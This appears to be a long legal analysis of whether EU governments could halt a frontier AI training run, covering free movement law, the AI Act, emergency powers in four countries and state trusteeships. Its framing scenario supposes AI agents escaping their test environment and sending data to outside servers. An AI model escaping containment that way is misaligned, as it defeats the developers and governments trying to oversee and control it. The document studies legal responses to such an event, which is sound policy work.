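The governments' best argument starts with the Court's definition of national security. An AI system that its developer cannot control, and that can break into other people's computers, might seriously destabilise a country's economic structures or directly threaten its population. The definition mentions terrorism only as an example and does not expressly require anyone to intend the harm, and a foreseeable threat is enough.

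The governments could then point to the wording of the AI Act. The directive in the surveillance cases required the judges to distinguish between the state and private companies, but the AI Act's military and security exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity". In this it seems to resemble the older data protection directive, under which the airlines' transfers fell outside EU law. The AI Act also barely regulates models still in training. In the surveillance cases, EU law already regulated exactly what the operators were doing with the data, whereas here the governments could argue that their orders conflict with no EU rule.

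The developer would reply that the orders bind private companies in a civilian business. The developer is also buying computing services from another member state. The treaty's free movement rules protect that trade whether or not the AI Act applies, so the orders are still subject to EU law despite the gap in the Act. The Act could not change this, because ordinary legislation ranks below the treaties. Vogiatzoglou argues that the Act's national security exclusion conflicts with the Court's case law on this point.

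The developer also has a good argument from the wording. The clause that preserves national powers refers to entities that a state has *entrusted* with security tasks, such as a contractor working for an intelligence service. A company ordered to stop its own commercial project is not carrying out a security task. Under the Austrian data protection ruling, judges look at the nature of the activity that the EU rule covers. Renting chips to train a commercial model is not national security work, even if the government has security reasons for ending it.

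The developer's case seems clearly stronger, mainly because the project crosses a border. The governments would have a better case if the developer, its machines, its investors and its customers were all in one country, because the free movement rules generally do not apply to purely domestic situations. Few frontier projects are likely to be confined to one country in this way.

EU law would still apply if country B sent its own police to unplug the machines instead of imposing a duty on a company. The distinction between the state's own work and duties on companies belongs to the law on communications data, where an agency can copy a signal without interfering in anyone's business. Unplugging the machines, by contrast, would end a service that the treaty protects. In *ZZ*, EU law applied even though the state had acted entirely through its own officials.

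Two parts of the data retention case law should hold for any subject, including AI: the definition of national security and the rule that invoking it does not stop EU law from applying. The strict conditions on retention orders are less certain to apply to an AI halt. The Court developed them to protect the privacy and free expression of entire populations, whereas a halt would mainly affect one company's property and freedom to do business, where the Court usually allows governments more latitude. Judges might therefore accept a halt on weaker evidence than they would demand for mass surveillance. They might also borrow from *B. K.* and hold that EU law applies but must not hinder the state in dealing with a grave emergency. A government might then be able to skip a slow procedure but still face judicial review afterwards.

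Even if EU law applies, the halt could still be lawful. The governments would have to justify their orders under EU law, much as Estonia has to justify its refusal of Huawei equipment.

National judges would hear the case first, and they may be less willing than the Court of Justice to second-guess their own governments. After *La Quadrature du Net*, the French government asked the country's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, to disregard the ruling, arguing that the Court of Justice had exceeded its powers. The Conseil d'État refused in April 2021, but said it would set EU law aside if applying that law left constitutional requirements, such as protecting the nation's fundamental interests, without effective guarantees.

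A final ruling would probably come long after the training run had ended. The Austrian data protection case took two years at the Court of Justice alone, although the Court has faster procedures for urgent cases. In the Estonian case, more than three years passed between Elisa's complaint and the Advocate General's opinion. By then, Courthouse News reported, Elisa had replaced most of its network equipment with Nokia's.

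## Could one country stop AI training on its own?

If EU law does apply to a national halt, country A or country B would have to comply with both the free movement rules and the AI Act. The free movement rules forbid national obstacles to business between member states unless the government can justify them. The AI Act matters because, where an EU law fully regulates a subject, a state may add its own restrictions only through a narrow treaty procedure.

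### Whose freedom a halt restricts

In *Commission v Hungary* (2026), a dispute over mining fees, the Court of Justice (CJEU) repeated that a measure restricts the freedom to do business in another member state if it prohibits or impedes that business or makes it less attractive. An order to stop work would easily meet this low threshold.

The freedom to provide services is most directly at stake, because the developer in A rents its machines from an operator in B. The treaty protects both sides of that contract. B would block a sale to another member state if it ordered the operator to switch off the machines, and A would block the purchase if it forbade the developer to continue the run.

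Freedom of establishment is the right to set up, buy and run a business in another member state. It would apply if a company from a third member state owned the developer or the data centre, even indirectly. In one case, Hungary stopped Xella Magyarország, a Hungarian maker of building materials, from buying a Hungarian quarry company. Xella's parent was a German company owned by a Luxembourg company, but Hungary objected to a Bermuda company further up the ownership chain. The CJEU held in *The objective of ensuring the supply of gravel, sand and clay* (2023) that the German and Luxembourg owners were enough to bring the purchase under freedom of establishment. An American cloud company that owns a data centre in B through an Irish subsidiary could probably claim the same protection.

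The free movement of capital protects people who invest in a company without controlling it, including those from outside the EU. A pause of a few weeks would hardly deter them, but an indefinite ban might well do so. The rules on free movement of goods would matter mainly if a government blocked chip deliveries or stopped the developer from taking its machines abroad.

### Which reasons are good enough

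The treaty lets states restrict these freedoms on grounds of public policy (roughly, the basic rules of social order), public security and public health. *Campus Oil* (1984) was the first case to extend public security to the economy. The Irish state had bought the country's only working oil refinery to keep it from closing, and it made importers buy part of their supplies there at prices the government set. Ireland won because, as Huhta (2023) explains in *The Evolution of the Public Security Defence in EU Free Movement Law*, the Court held that petroleum products were "of fundamental importance for a country's existence", since public services and even people's survival depended on them.

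The Court attached three conditions to the exception. A state cannot use it if EU law already provides the necessary protection, may not act for economic reasons, and may not go further than necessary. EU rules on oil stocks existed at the time, but the judges thought they gave Ireland "certain guarantees" but no "unconditional assurance". Critics called the Irish scheme protectionist. Huhta finds that the Court has since cited *Campus Oil* mostly to explain why another government's measure does not meet its standard.

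Hungary's quarry case is an example of such a failure. The government argued that foreign control threatened the supply of gravel, sand and clay to local builders. The Court replied that only a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society would justify the restriction. It has accepted supplies of petroleum, telecommunications and energy as interests of that kind, but it refused to add gravel. A government that halted an AI project would have a stronger case. It would argue that an uncontrolled model could break into power grids, telephone networks or banks, and the Court has already accepted energy and telecommunications, at least, as fundamental interests.

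Proving the threat would be harder. In the mining fee case, Hungary had required large producers of sand, gravel and cement to pay 90% of their earnings above a price set by the government. It argued that a shortage was likely and that a state need not wait until supplies were in danger. The CJEU held that a mere "likelihood" is neither a genuine nor a present threat. It also confirmed that the state must prove its case with specific evidence, and Hungary had offered no such evidence of a shortage.

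General worry about advanced AI would therefore fail this test too. In the hypothetical case, officials could cite the escape as evidence, but they would still have to show that the danger persists after the developer's claimed fix. If the judges follow the Advocate General's opinion in the pending Huawei case, officials could rely on specific evidence of a future risk.

The Court has also given states more leeway in public health cases. In a 2003 judgment on Danish restrictions on foods with added vitamins, it accepted that a state may act before scientists have settled how large a risk is, if it has first thoroughly assessed the best available evidence. Denmark still lost, because it had refused whole groups of products without assessing the risk of each. A government could argue that loss of control over an AI model threatens human life and deserves the same approach, but no court has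 yet ruled on that argument.

### Proportionality

A halt must also be *proportionate*, meaning suitable for its purpose and no more restrictive than that purpose requires. The CJEU's *Association Eglise de scientologie de Paris* (2000) shows that a state can fail this kind of review even when nobody disputes that its concerns are legitimate. French law required prior permission for any foreign investment that might threaten public policy or public security, without specifying which investments those were. The Scientology organisation and a British trust challenged the rule. The Court found that investors could not tell when they needed permission, so the system breached the principle of legal certainty.

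In the same judgment the Court said that people affected by a security restriction must be able to challenge it in court, and that the restriction is unlawful if a milder one would work. But it accepted that checking an investment in advance may be necessary, because money is hard to trace and block once it has entered a country. A similar argument could support an early halt to training, because a later order may achieve little once somebody has copied a model's weights and taken them abroad.

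For the hypothetical developer, the milder options would include disconnecting the machines from the internet, suspending all work with agents while training continued, and letting outside experts examine the model. Country B would have to explain why these would not be enough, but it would not have to rule out every conceivable alternative, as the Court made clear in a 2015 case about Scotland's minimum price for alcohol. Disconnection seems the hardest option to dismiss, since it would prevent the model from attacking outside servers. The government's best answer is probably that the agents have already got out once and nobody yet understands how.

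Judges also look for consistency. In 2021 Hungary began requiring exporters of construction materials to notify the state and give it the first chance to buy. Szpunar (2025), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar delivered on 6 February 2025*, thought this requirement unsuitable for securing supplies because it did not cover sales inside Hungary. Country B would have a similar problem if it stopped the foreign developer but let a local company carry on with a similar model and similar safeguards. Hungary's mining fee fell on four of the 340 companies in the sector, three of them with owners in other member states. Rules that single out the largest AI training runs could easily fall mostly on foreign-owned companies too, in a country whose own companies are small.

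### Does the AI Act leave any room?

A state can satisfy all these tests and still lose if the AI Act leaves no room for national measures on the subject. The Act rests mainly on Article 114 TFEU, the EU's internal market power. According to Recital 1, it prevents member states from restricting the "development, marketing and use of AI systems" unless it explicitly authorises them to. Smuha (2025) reads the Act the same way in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*.

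The Act displaces more national law than its list of duties suggests. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) argued that the Commission's draft occupied the field of all AI systems, including those on which it placed hardly any duties, and that states would have to disapply conflicting national rules. *Legal Imaginations of the AI Act*, an article in the *Common Market Law Review*, calls the final Act a "constitutional oddity" because it displaces so much national law while imposing substantive duties on so few.

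Under Article 2(8), reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 2 AI Act*, the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of AI systems or models before they reach the market or enter service. The word "development" in the recitals sounds as though it includes training, but recitals only help judges interpret an article and cannot override it. If the Act does not apply to a training run, it is hard to see how it could stop a member state from regulating one.

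The developer would probably answer by citing Recital 25, which says that the Act "should not undermine research and development activity", and argue that the legislators deliberately left research unregulated, so a national ban would frustrate their choice. The developer could add that the Act touches on training in one place, by requiring a company to tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will exceed the computing threshold for systemic risk, which may be long before training ends. These arguments are respectable, but the notice requirement doesn't establish when training is too dangerous to continue. When the EU declines to regulate something, the states normally remain free to do so within the limits of the treaty. The governments seem to have the better case, though no court has decided the question.

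The result would change once the developer released the model. The Commission could then use Article 93 of the AI Act, and a national ban would face obstacles in both the Act and the condition in *Campus Oil* that EU law must not already provide the protection. The government could still invoke the Act's national security clause, with the difficulties that entails.

Recital 9 of the AI Act preserves national laws, such as those on labour and the protection of minors, that limit the use of some AI systems while pursuing other legitimate aims, provided those laws are not specific to AI. An order to stop training therefore looks safer under a general law on public order or electricity supply than under a new national AI statute.

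### The exception in Article 114

If a court decided that the AI Act did cover training, a government could turn to Article 114 itself. Paragraphs 4 to 10 let a state depart from a harmonising law, but mostly under conditions that an AI emergency would not meet:

- **Keeping an existing law.** Under paragraph 4, a state may keep national rules that it already had if they serve major needs such as public security, health or the environment. It has to notify the Commission and give its reasons.
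- **Introducing a new law.** Paragraph 5 is much stricter. The state needs new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment, and the problem must be specific to that state and have arisen after the EU adopted its law.

The Commission has six months to approve or reject the national rules, and if it does not decide in time, they count as approved. It can extend this deadline by up to six months if the matter is complex and there is no danger to human health. A state may not apply a new rule while it waits for the decision. As with Articles 346 and 347, the Commission or another government can take a suspected abuse straight to the Court of Justice.

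Fear of losing control over an AI model is not an environmental problem, and it is not specific to one country. The region of Upper Austria failed on similar grounds when it tried to ban genetically modified crops and animals in 2003. The Commission rejected the ban because there was no new evidence and no problem specific to the region. The Court of Justice upheld the rejection in 2007, more than four years after the region sought the ban.

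Article 114(4) TFEU might help a state whose emergency law is older than the AI Act, because it lets states keep existing national rules for reasons that include public security. Under Article 114(10), harmonising laws should, where appropriate, let states take provisional measures under EU supervision. The AI Act contains such a safeguard for AI systems but not for general-purpose models.

### Telling Brussels in advance

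A state that wants to stop AI training by general rule may also have to wait before adopting the rule. Directive 2015/1535 requires governments to send draft *technical regulations* to the Commission and then postpone adoption for three months. The term covers requirements for products and general rules on online services, including bans. A ban on renting out computing power for large training runs would probably count as a rule on online services. The duty should not apply to an order to one company, because that is not a general rule.

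Hungary's export procedure shows that the EU enforces its notification rules strictly. As Szpunar recounts, Hungary notified a draft on 30 June 2021 and published a different version eight days later. It also moved the start date from October to July without notifying the change. The CJEU's *Free Movement of Goods* (2025) records that the Court found a breach on both counts. Companies can also have an unnotified technical rule set aside in national courts, as the Court has held since 1996.

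The directive waives the waiting period if "serious and unforeseeable circumstances" affecting public health or safety oblige a state to legislate at once. For rules on services, threats to public policy also qualify. The government must still send the text to the Commission and explain the urgency. Hungary claimed urgency because it feared a shortage, but Szpunar replied that the situation must be actual, not merely potential.

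An escape like the one in the hypothetical case is actual enough, but it may not be unforeseeable. The developer could cite the Hugging Face break-in and von der Leyen's speech as evidence that it was foreseeable. A government that had seen the danger coming and done nothing might have difficulty claiming surprise. This is a good reason to draft and notify any general rules before an emergency.

### Would the work simply move?

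An obvious objection to country B shutting off the machines alone is that the developer can send its copies of the weights to country C or the United States and look for machines there. B would lose the investment and its officials could no longer monitor the model, while its population would face much the same risk.

This is also a legal objection, because a measure that does not work is not suitable. Its strength depends on the government's aim. A ban in one member state does very little to slow AI development as a whole. But if the government wants to contain one model that its developer may be unable to control, a delay of even a few weeks is useful, because investigators could examine the machines and logs before anyone wiped them, and other governments would have time to prepare.

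Moving a large training run is also difficult because the developer needs thousands of suitable chips in one place, and Europe has few such places. JUPITER is one, but the operators of a public supercomputer are unlikely to accept a run that another government has just stopped on safety grounds. Commercial providers elsewhere may already have customers waiting. The country that hosts the machines could therefore have a great deal of power over a particular run, even if it has none over AI development as a whole.

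Country A governs the company, so its order could forbid the managers to continue the run anywhere, including abroad. The developer could try to escape by moving its registered seat, which EU law allows, but that takes months. Selling the weights to a foreign company would be quicker, so A would need to forbid that too. If B also acted against the machines, the two orders would leave far fewer gaps than either alone.

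Sometimes one country controls something that nobody else can supply. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that produce the most advanced chips, and in 2023 the Dutch government introduced its own export licences for more of the company's equipment. EU trade law allowed this because it lets a state restrict some exports on grounds of public security. One government's decision can therefore have effects worldwide, but this measure restricts future chip production and would not interrupt a training run already under way.

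A government that tried to stop a developer from relocating by banning it from shipping its chips abroad might breach EU law. Trade with countries outside the EU is an exclusive EU competence, and when Hungary failed to justify its export procedure on security grounds, the CJEU held that the procedure also encroached on that competence.

### The order most likely to survive

The safest way for a country to halt training is to order one developer, or the operator of its machines, to stop for a short fixed period. The order would describe the incident and the evidence, explain why disconnecting the machines was not enough, and state what the developer must do to have it lifted. The developer would have a chance to respond, after the order takes effect if necessary, and could go to court. The directive does not require advance notice of such an order, which probably does not conflict with the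 AI Act while the model is still in training.

The time limit on a halt has to be genuine. Hungary introduced its mining fee for the duration of the pandemic, then extended it because of the war in Ukraine, and the fee was still in force when the Commission sued in February 2024. A government that kept renewing a 30-day halt on the same evidence would soon have to defend something close to a permanent ban.

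An open-ended ban on all large training runs would be the hardest to defend. The government would have to show that projects that had done nothing wrong posed a present threat, and explain why a ban in one country would make anyone safer. It would probably have to notify the ban and wait three months. If the AI Act turned out to cover training, Article 114 would offer almost no way to depart from the Act. A short moratorium on one risky technique, adopted after an incident had shown that several developers shared the same fault, would be easier to defend. During an emergency declared under IMERA, the EU's internal market crisis law, either measure would also have to avoid the restrictions that law forbids.

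An unlawful ban can last for years. Hungary introduced its export procedure in July 2021, and the Court did not rule against it until November 2025. The procedure was still in place after the judgment, according to Daily News Hungary's *Hungary risks EU fines*. A developer could ask a national judge to suspend the ban without waiting for the Commission, and could later claim damages. But a judge told that lives may be at risk is unlikely to let training restart before hearing the whole case.

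## What do national emergency laws allow?

A short, reasoned order to one company is the halt most likely to be upheld under EU law, but national law must provide the power to issue it. In normal times a minister cannot close a lawful business just because he or she is worried about it. Most countries have special laws that give the government wider powers in a crisis, and in the spring of 2020 Italy and Spain used theirs to stop much of their economies because of Covid-19.

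| Regime | Trigger | Who decides | Duration and parliament's role | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, state of tension | Undefined; in practice, a serious international crisis | Parliament, by two thirds of votes cast | No fixed end; parliament can revoke measures | Unlocks laws on wartime supply |
| Germany, state of defence | Armed attack, or an imminent threat of one | Elected chamber, by two thirds, with the consent of the chamber of state governments | Until both chambers end it | The same, with wider federal powers |
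| Germany, police law of the *Länder* (federal states) | Concrete danger to public safety | Police or local authorities | While the danger lasts; no vote | Any necessary and proportionate order |
| Spain, state of alarm | Disaster, major accident, epidemic, shortages | Cabinet | 15 days; only Congress can extend it | Requisition, temporary occupation |
| Spain, state of exception | Grave disturbance of public order | Cabinet, once Congress has agreed | 30 days, renewable for 30 | Temporary suspension of a business |
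| Italy, decree-law | Extraordinary necessity and urgency | Cabinet | Lapses after 60 days unless parliament converts it | Whatever a statute could do |
| Italy, civil protection emergency | Natural or man-made calamity | Cabinet | Up to 12 months, renewable for 12; no vote | Orders that depart from existing law |
| France, prefect's requisition | Actual or foreseeable threat to public order, health or safety | Prefect, the state's local representative | Until the threat ends; no vote | Use of goods, services and staff |
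| France, state of emergency | Imminent danger from serious disorder, or a public calamity | Cabinet | 12 days, then only by statute | Searches, closure of public venues, requisition |

Legislators wrote most of these triggers with war, disaster, epidemic or riot in mind. In the hypothetical case, agents have left their test environment and sent data to outside servers, but nothing has visibly broken down. Meeting the trigger is therefore usually a bigger obstacle than the limits of the powers that come with it.

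### Germany: war powers and police powers

German law provides for no general civil state of emergency. The Weimar constitution had let the president rule by decree, and the drafters of the 1949 Basic Law, the present constitution, left such a power out. The emergency articles that parliament added in 1968 deal mainly with war.

Article 80a of Germany's Basic Law covers the state of tension, which lawyers generally take to mean an international crisis likely to end in an armed attack. Article 115a covers the state of defence, which requires such an attack or an imminent threat of one. Germany has never declared either. A developer that loses control of its model has not carried out an armed attack. A foreign state's use of AI to cause damage comparable to bombing might count as one, but no court has had to decide.

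Even a declaration would be of limited help. The main statute it makes available for regulating industry, the Economic Safeguarding Act of 1965, lets the government regulate the production, delivery and use of goods so that soldiers and civilians get what they need. Officials could perhaps use it to give hospitals priority over a training run for equipment. But the Act is meant to secure supplies, and using it to stop a dangerous project would stretch that purpose. Parliament can also approve the use of individual safeguarding laws without declaring a state of tension, usually by simple majority, but still only for defence purposes. The energy law used for the 2022 takeovers has a separate trigger.

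Article 35 of Germany's Basic Law covers natural disasters and "especially grave accidents". A Land that faces one can ask for help from other Länder's police, the federal police and the army, and the federal government can send them itself if the danger extends beyond one Land. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down hijacked planes, but accepted that an accident can be covered even if somebody causes it deliberately, and that Article 35 can apply before a disaster happens if the disaster is almost certain. An AI system about to disable several hospitals could meet that standard. However, Article 35 only provides people and equipment. Soldiers sent to a data centre at a Land's request would still need a power under that Land's police law to switch off the machines.

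In Germany, police law is probably a likelier tool than the constitution's emergency provisions. Each of the 16 Länder has a statute with a general clause that lets the authorities take the measures necessary to avert a danger to public safety, without a declaration or a vote. The danger must be "concrete", meaning that if nobody intervenes, events will probably soon damage something the law protects, such as life, health, property or the working of state institutions. The greater the possible harm, the less probable German courts require it to be. This standard suits a feared loss of control better than any of the constitutional triggers do, because the feared harm is very large and nobody can say how likely it is.

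The authorities would still need facts about the particular model. If the facts support only a suspicion of danger, the courts generally allow provisional measures to find out whether the danger is real. Suspending the run for a few days while experts read the logs would be such a measure.

Authorities can issue an order to the person whose conduct creates the danger or to whoever controls the object that poses it. If country B were Germany, its authorities could order the data centre's operator to disconnect the machines, although there is nobody they could order to do so under the AI Act. They could also seize drives that hold copies of the weights. If the operator refused to comply, officials could carry out the order themselves. A legal challenge normally suspends such an order, but the authority can make it enforceable at once. An administrative court then decides in summary proceedings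 whether to restore the suspension.

The general clause empowers an authority only within its own Land, and few local offices could judge whether an AI model is dangerous. Courts accept the clause for new dangers mainly as a stopgap, and expect parliament to pass a specific law if serious interference continues. Covid-19 is the best precedent. In March 2020 the Länder closed shops and restaurants mostly under a similar general clause in the federal infection law, and in November 2022 the Federal Administrative Court upheld Saxony's early closure of restaurants and sports facilities on that basis. By analogy, a German court might well accept a halt of a few weeks under the police clause, but would be much less likely to accept one that lasted a year.

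### Spain: strong powers that come late

Article 116 of the Spanish constitution provides for states of alarm, exception and siege, in rising order of severity. Under the implementing law, *Ley Orgánica 4/1981* (BOE, 1981), the grounds for a state of alarm include catastrophes "such as" earthquakes, floods and accidents of great magnitude. These are only examples, so a power grid shutdown caused by an AI system could probably qualify.

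The hypothetical incident probably could not justify a state of alarm. The cabinet may declare one when a listed disturbance "occurs", whereas a state of siege covers insurrection or an attack on the country's independence that occurs *or threatens to occur*. The legislators evidently could have included threats in the state of alarm too, but did so only for the state of siege. The government could reply that the agents' escape was itself the accident, but the law also requires that ordinary powers be unable to maintain normal life, and a leak of data to a few servers hardly meets that condition.

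Once the trigger is met, the government's powers are well suited to halting an AI project. It may temporarily occupy industries, factories and "premises of any kind" other than private homes, which would include a data centre. It may also requisition goods and compel people to work, so it could make the developer's engineers help investigators. People who suffer damage through no fault of their own are entitled to compensation. The data centre's other customers could probably claim this, but the developer would have more difficulty.

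The state of exception gives the authorities something closer to an express power to halt. Under Article 26, they may temporarily suspend the activities of a business that could cause or contribute to a disturbance of public order. But Congress, the lower house, must agree first, and public order must already be so disturbed that ordinary powers cannot restore it.

Spain has declared a national state of alarm three times, once for an air traffic controllers' crisis and twice for Covid-19 (Marín Gámez 2023, contents). In the first case, in December 2010, controllers walked out, the airspace closed and the government put the controllers under military authority. A state of alarm can therefore be aimed at one sector, though in 2010 the disruption was obvious to everyone.

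The state of alarm of 14 March 2020 closed shops, bars and schools. Two weeks later the government stopped most of the remaining non-essential work with an ordinary decree-law, an urgent act of the cabinet that takes effect at once and lapses unless Congress approves it within 30 days. It put employees of non-essential businesses on compulsory paid leave from 30 March to 9 April (BOE, 2020). The decree-law appeared on a Sunday, and companies that could not stop immediately could use the Monday only for indispensable tasks, according to the British Chamber of Commerce in Spain's *El Real Decreto-ley 10/2020* (2020). Congress approved the decree-law on 9 April, the last day of the leave (Congreso de los Diputados, 2020).

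The government had stopped the companies by sending their staff home on leave. Its declared priority was to limit people's movement as far as possible. *Permiso retribuido obligatorio y recuperable para empresas con servicios no esenciales* (2020), by the law firm Gómez-Acebo & Pombo, explained that the leave could not be combined with remote work, so people who could work from home kept working. Most of an AI company's engineers would have been among them. A training run needs few people on site, so the machines would have kept running.

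More than fifty deputies of the right-wing party Vox challenged the first state of alarm. The Constitutional Court (Tribunal Constitucional) struck down the home confinement by six votes to five in *Sentencia 148/2021, de 14 de julio de 2021* (2021). Muñoz Gómez explains in *El control de constitucionalidad del estado de alarma* that the majority held that the rules had suspended freedom of movement, not merely limited it. Article 55 of the constitution allows a suspension only under a state of exception or siege. The court let the business closures stand but removed the health minister's power to change or widen them.

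Garrido López (2026), in *Restricción intensa versus suspensión de derechos*, finds the court's reasoning inconsistent. The court had treated an especially intense restriction as a suspension, yet it did not apply this idea to freedom of enterprise, even though closing a business stops it from trading just as confinement stops a person from travelling. If judges followed his criticism, an order that stopped a company's work completely might also count as a suspension, and Article 55 does not allow the government to suspend freedom of enterprise. Under current case law, a Spanish government can treat a temporary closure as a limit on that freedom, and a state of alarm permits such limits.

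The second challenge, decided in the Tribunal Constitucional's *Sentencia 183/2021, de 27 de octubre de 2021* (2021), concerned the state of alarm of October 2020, which Congress had extended for six months in a single vote. The court annulled the extension because nothing justified fixing so long a period in advance and because the extension weakened Congress's control. A government that wanted a long halt under a state of alarm would have to return to Congress regularly with fresh reasons.

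### Italy: a flexible decree

The Italian constitution has no emergency regime except for war, but Article 77 lets the cabinet adopt decree-laws "in extraordinary cases of necessity and urgency". Unlike the Spanish state of alarm, this power is not limited to a list of disasters, so evidence that a developer was losing control of a model could plausibly justify using it. A decree-law could suspend the project directly or authorise a minister to do so.

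Since 2007, Italy's Constitutional Court has struck down decree-laws that evidently lacked urgency, and since 1996 it has barred governments from simply reissuing a decree that parliament let lapse. It also examines laws written for a single case more closely than general ones.

Italy's second instrument is the civil protection emergency, which covers calamities "of natural origin or deriving from human activity" that call for extraordinary powers for a limited time (Corte costituzionale, *Sentenza 198/2021*, 2021). The reference to human activity would help a government invoke it over a feared AI accident. Once the cabinet has declared the emergency, the prime minister can issue orders that depart from existing laws. The orders must respect general legal principles and EU law, so the free movement rules would still apply.

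Italy's cabinet declared such an emergency for six months on 31 January 2020, citing the "health risk" from the new coronavirus, when the country had confirmed only two cases. This is the best precedent in the four countries for acting on a danger that has barely reached the country. But the epidemic was already killing people in China, and the World Health Organization (WHO) had declared an international emergency the day before.

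In Italy, a decree-law of 23 February 2020 authorised the prime minister to take any adequate measure against the Covid-19 epidemic. On that basis, he issued a decree on 22 March that suspended all industrial and commercial production outside a list of exempt sectors (Gazzetta Ufficiale, *Decreto del Presidente del Consiglio dei Ministri 22 marzo 2020*, 2020). The decree took effect the next day, and companies had until 25 March to finish winding down. Plants that run continuously could keep operating if a sudden stop would damage them or risk an accident, provided they told the prefect.

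The decree suspended sectors with 2.1 million companies and 7.1 million workers, according to Istat's *Memoria scritta dell'Istituto nazionale di statistica* (2020), which the national statistics office submitted to the Senate that April. These sectors produced 39.5% of value added in industry and market services, excluding finance. The closure was looser in practice. Istat's later survey of companies with at least three workers, *Situazione e prospettive delle imprese nell'emergenza sanitaria Covid-19* (2020), found that 45% had stayed suspended until 4 May and another 22.5% had reopened earlier, about a quarter of them after asking for an exemption.

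An AI laboratory would have stayed open throughout, because information and communication services and scientific research were exempt. Even suspended companies could continue any work they could do remotely.

The constitutional challenge came from Frosinone, where a man contested a €400 fine for leaving his home on 20 April 2020. The local judge argued that the government had in effect received parliament's power to legislate, which only war could justify. The Constitutional Court upheld the decree-law in force on that date, which had replaced the one from February, because it contained a closed list of measures, required them to be proportionate to the actual risk, set time limits and made the government report to parliament every fifteen days.

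The court did not examine the February decree-law, which had allowed unspecified "further" measures. The decree of 22 March had expired six days before the man went out, so the earlier law had no bearing on his fine. The judgment therefore does not settle whether closing Italian industry had a sound legal basis. It also dealt only with the division of power between government and parliament, not with the freedom to run a business. An AI decree-law modelled on the one the court upheld would list the permitted orders and set an end date.

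### France: foreseeable threats

French law matters because Mistral has its headquarters in Paris and its computing site nearby. The best-known French regime is the state of emergency under a 1955 law, which the government used after the November 2015 terrorist attacks. It is poorly suited to halting an AI project because the orders it allows against businesses mostly concern theatres, bars and other meeting places.

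French requisition powers fit better. In urgent cases, a prefect whose ordinary means are insufficient can requisition goods, services and the people needed to operate them to counter an actual or foreseeable threat to public order, health or safety. The prefect can prescribe any useful measure until the threat ends. Prefects have used this power to make strikers reopen fuel depots, for example in 2022 and 2023. Since 2023, the cabinet can also requisition people, goods and services in response to a current or foreseeable threat to the protection of the population or to activities essential to the nation. To stop a run, French officials could requisition the data centre's services and then suspend them. The state would have to pay compensation, and the operator could object that the power is meant to keep services running.

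France also has a precedent for switching off a technology. During riots in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, the prime minister had TikTok blocked there in May 2024, although no provision of the 1955 law clearly covered this. The Conseil d'État annulled the decision in April 2025, long after the two-week ban had ended, because the government had set no end date and had not sought alternatives. The court accepted that exceptional circumstances can justify blocking such a service if this is indispensable, but only for a limited time while the government looks for milder measures. A French order to halt an AI project could fail for the same reasons, but under this ruling a short one could be lawful without express statutory authority.

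### What the closures of 2020 prove

The closures of 2020 show that European governments can stop whole industries within days. Italy gave its factories three days to close and Spain gave employers about one, and neither government waited for a court or a parliamentary vote. The Spanish and Italian court rulings came more than a year later.

A government may not be able to stop an AI project as easily as Italy closed businesses during the pandemic. By 22 March 2020 Italy had reported more than 5,000 deaths, and that day's decree cited the WHO's declaration and the advice of a scientific committee. Few companies disputed that there was an epidemic. In the hypothetical AI case, the evidence consists of logs held by the developer, which says it has fixed the fault. No international body comparable to the WHO could confirm that control of a model is being lost. The AI Act's scientific panel comes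 closest, but it sends its alerts to the AI Office, not to national cabinets.

The 2020 measures also applied to whole sectors, and neighbouring countries were imposing their own restrictions at the time. A single developer ordered to stop while its competitors continued would have more reason to resist and sue.

Governments could arrange for expert evidence before an emergency. An order of 3 February 2020 created the committee whose advice Italy cited, almost seven weeks before the factories closed. A similar panel for AI, with access to developers' logs, would give a cabinet evidence to rely on when the developer disputes the danger.

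## Could a government take over an AI company as Germany did in energy?

A closure order leaves a company's managers in charge, so officials have to trust them to obey it and to account for every copy of the model. Germany went further in 2022 when it placed two Russian-owned energy businesses under *trusteeship*, which meant the state temporarily controlled their management while the owners kept their shares.

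### Gazprom Germania

Gazprom Germania, which belonged to the Russian state company Gazprom, traded, transported and stored gas. Weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Gazprom tried to transfer it to two obscure Russian firms. Buyers from outside the EU need the German government's approval to acquire critical infrastructure. Enerdata's *Germany's energy regulator takes over Gazprom Germania* reported that the economics ministry, then known as BMWK, wanted to find out who was behind the buyers. The ministry also feared that they would wind the company up.

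On 4 April 2022 Germany's economics ministry (BMWK) made the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for energy and telecoms networks, the trustee of Gazprom Germania. The order, quoted in Raue's *GAZPROM Germania under state control and now?*, transferred the shareholders' votes to the regulator and let it dismiss and instruct managers, who needed its approval to dispose of assets. In its announcement, the ministry cited the unclear legal situation and the breach of a duty to report the sale of the company (BMWK, 2022).

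The ministry relied on section 6 of the Foreign Trade and Payments Act. Cleary Trade Watch's *Germany Takes Over Control of German Gazprom Subsidiary* (2022) called this use of the investment rules unprecedented. The trusteeship was also open to legal challenge, because the Act arguably required a general regulation and the ministry had instead issued an order for a single company.

Four days after the order, the trustee, the Bundesnetzagentur (2022), announced that the company would appoint Egbert Laege, a former energy executive, as an administrator with full power of attorney alongside the existing managers. Business partners of WINGAS, a gas supplier in the group, learned that the trustee was preventing an uncontrolled outflow of funds and allowing only payments that kept the business running.

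On 17 June the ministry issued a new order under the Energy Security Act, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Fiduciary for Securing Energy for Europe (SEFE)*, which uses the company's new name. By then Russia had imposed sanctions on the group and stopped supplying it, so it had to buy gas elsewhere at very high prices. In November, seven months after taking control in a single day, the government raised its loan to the company to €13.8 billion and announced that it would take full ownership, according to Global Trade Alert's *Germany* (2022).

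### The Energy Security Act

The Act dates from the oil crisis of the 1970s, and an early version provided the legal basis for Germany's car-free Sundays in late 1973. It was mainly a rationing law. Hogan Lovells' *Neue Instrumente für die Versorgungssicherheit* explains that it contained no express power over individual companies, which is why the ministry had relied on foreign trade law instead. Parliament amended the Act in May 2022.

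The new section 17 sets three conditions, as the text in Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Gesetz zur Sicherung der Energieversorgung* (2023) shows:

- The company, or another company in its group, operates critical infrastructure in the energy sector.
- There is a concrete danger that without a trusteeship it will fail to do its part in keeping society supplied with energy.
- The failure threatens the security of supply.

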